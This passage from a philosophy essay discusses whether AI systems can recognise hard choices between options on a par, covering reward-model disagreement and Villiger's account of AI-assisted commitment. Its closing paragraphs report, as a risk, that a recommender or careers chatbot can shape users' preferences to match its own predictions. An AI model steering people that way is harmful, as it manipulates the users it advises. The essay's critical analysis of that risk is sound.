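Wang criticises both Chang and Goodman for not saying which kinds of AI they mean and for neglecting language models, which can easily describe a choice as hard, though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT existed. Wang also objects that they define hard choices in terms of reasons, when machines don't respond to reasons. This second objection is weaker, because a machine could flag a hard choice for a person who does respond to reasons, just as a smoke alarm can warn people of a fire without understanding the danger.

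Wang also asks why machines should have to recognise hard choices, since nobody demanded this of older decision software. Part of Wang's answer is that newer systems do more with less supervision. Another part is that we may distrust a machine that finds hard choices easy, just as we would be suspicious of someone who found it easy to choose between caring for his mother and fighting the Nazis.

Wang does not test the proposal to treat a choice as hard when several reward models disagree, and leaves that to others. The careers example suggests that the result depends on where the models come from.

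Suppose engineers train ten reward models on the same pooled answers. With too little data, the models might rank M and L differently, but with enough data, all ten will approach the same scores and rank M above L. But a choice that is hard in Wang's sense should stay hard however much data the engineers collect.

Engineers could instead train one model for each rater. If half the raters rank the careers M, L+, L and the other half rank them L+, L, M, every model will score L+ above L, while half will score M above both and half will score it below both. This is the pattern Wang wants, but it comes from disagreement among people who may each find the choice easy. If every rater is undecided and picks at random, each model will mostly fit the noise in one rater's answers. To find the range of weights that one person considers permissible, engineers would probably have to ask her about it,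 for example by having her give the least and the most that an hour of free time could be worth.

Wang doubts that ordinary raters could label hard choices directly, because they would have to distinguish incommensurate options from equal ones and from cases where they lack information. Relying on trained experts instead would be less democratic. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects did distinguish between not knowing how they ranked two gambles and ranking them the same, which gives some reason for optimism. But gambles on a word of the day are much simpler than most of the choices people want machines to make.

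### Help with making a commitment

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives AI a smaller role in hard choices. Talking to a language model can prompt someone to reflect on what she wants, much as talking to a friend can. Villiger thinks this can help her commit to one option and so create a new reason to choose it. But if the values of the options don't determine which choice is rational, the model's help doesn't change that.

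Villiger assumes an ideal assistant that has no biases and draws correct conclusions from its data. Real assistants may influence the commitments they are supposed to support. When discussing easy choices, Villiger repeats the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's warning that a recommendation program can become more accurate by changing people's preferences to match its predictions. For example, someone who keeps watching the films it suggests may come to like them.

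The risk is probably greater when options are on a par, because the person has no stronger reason for either option that would lead her to reject the advice. Suppose a careers chatbot uses the reward from the worked example, which ranks music above law only because L lost so often to L+. If its advice leads undecided users to commit to music, their later choices will appear to confirm the ranking.
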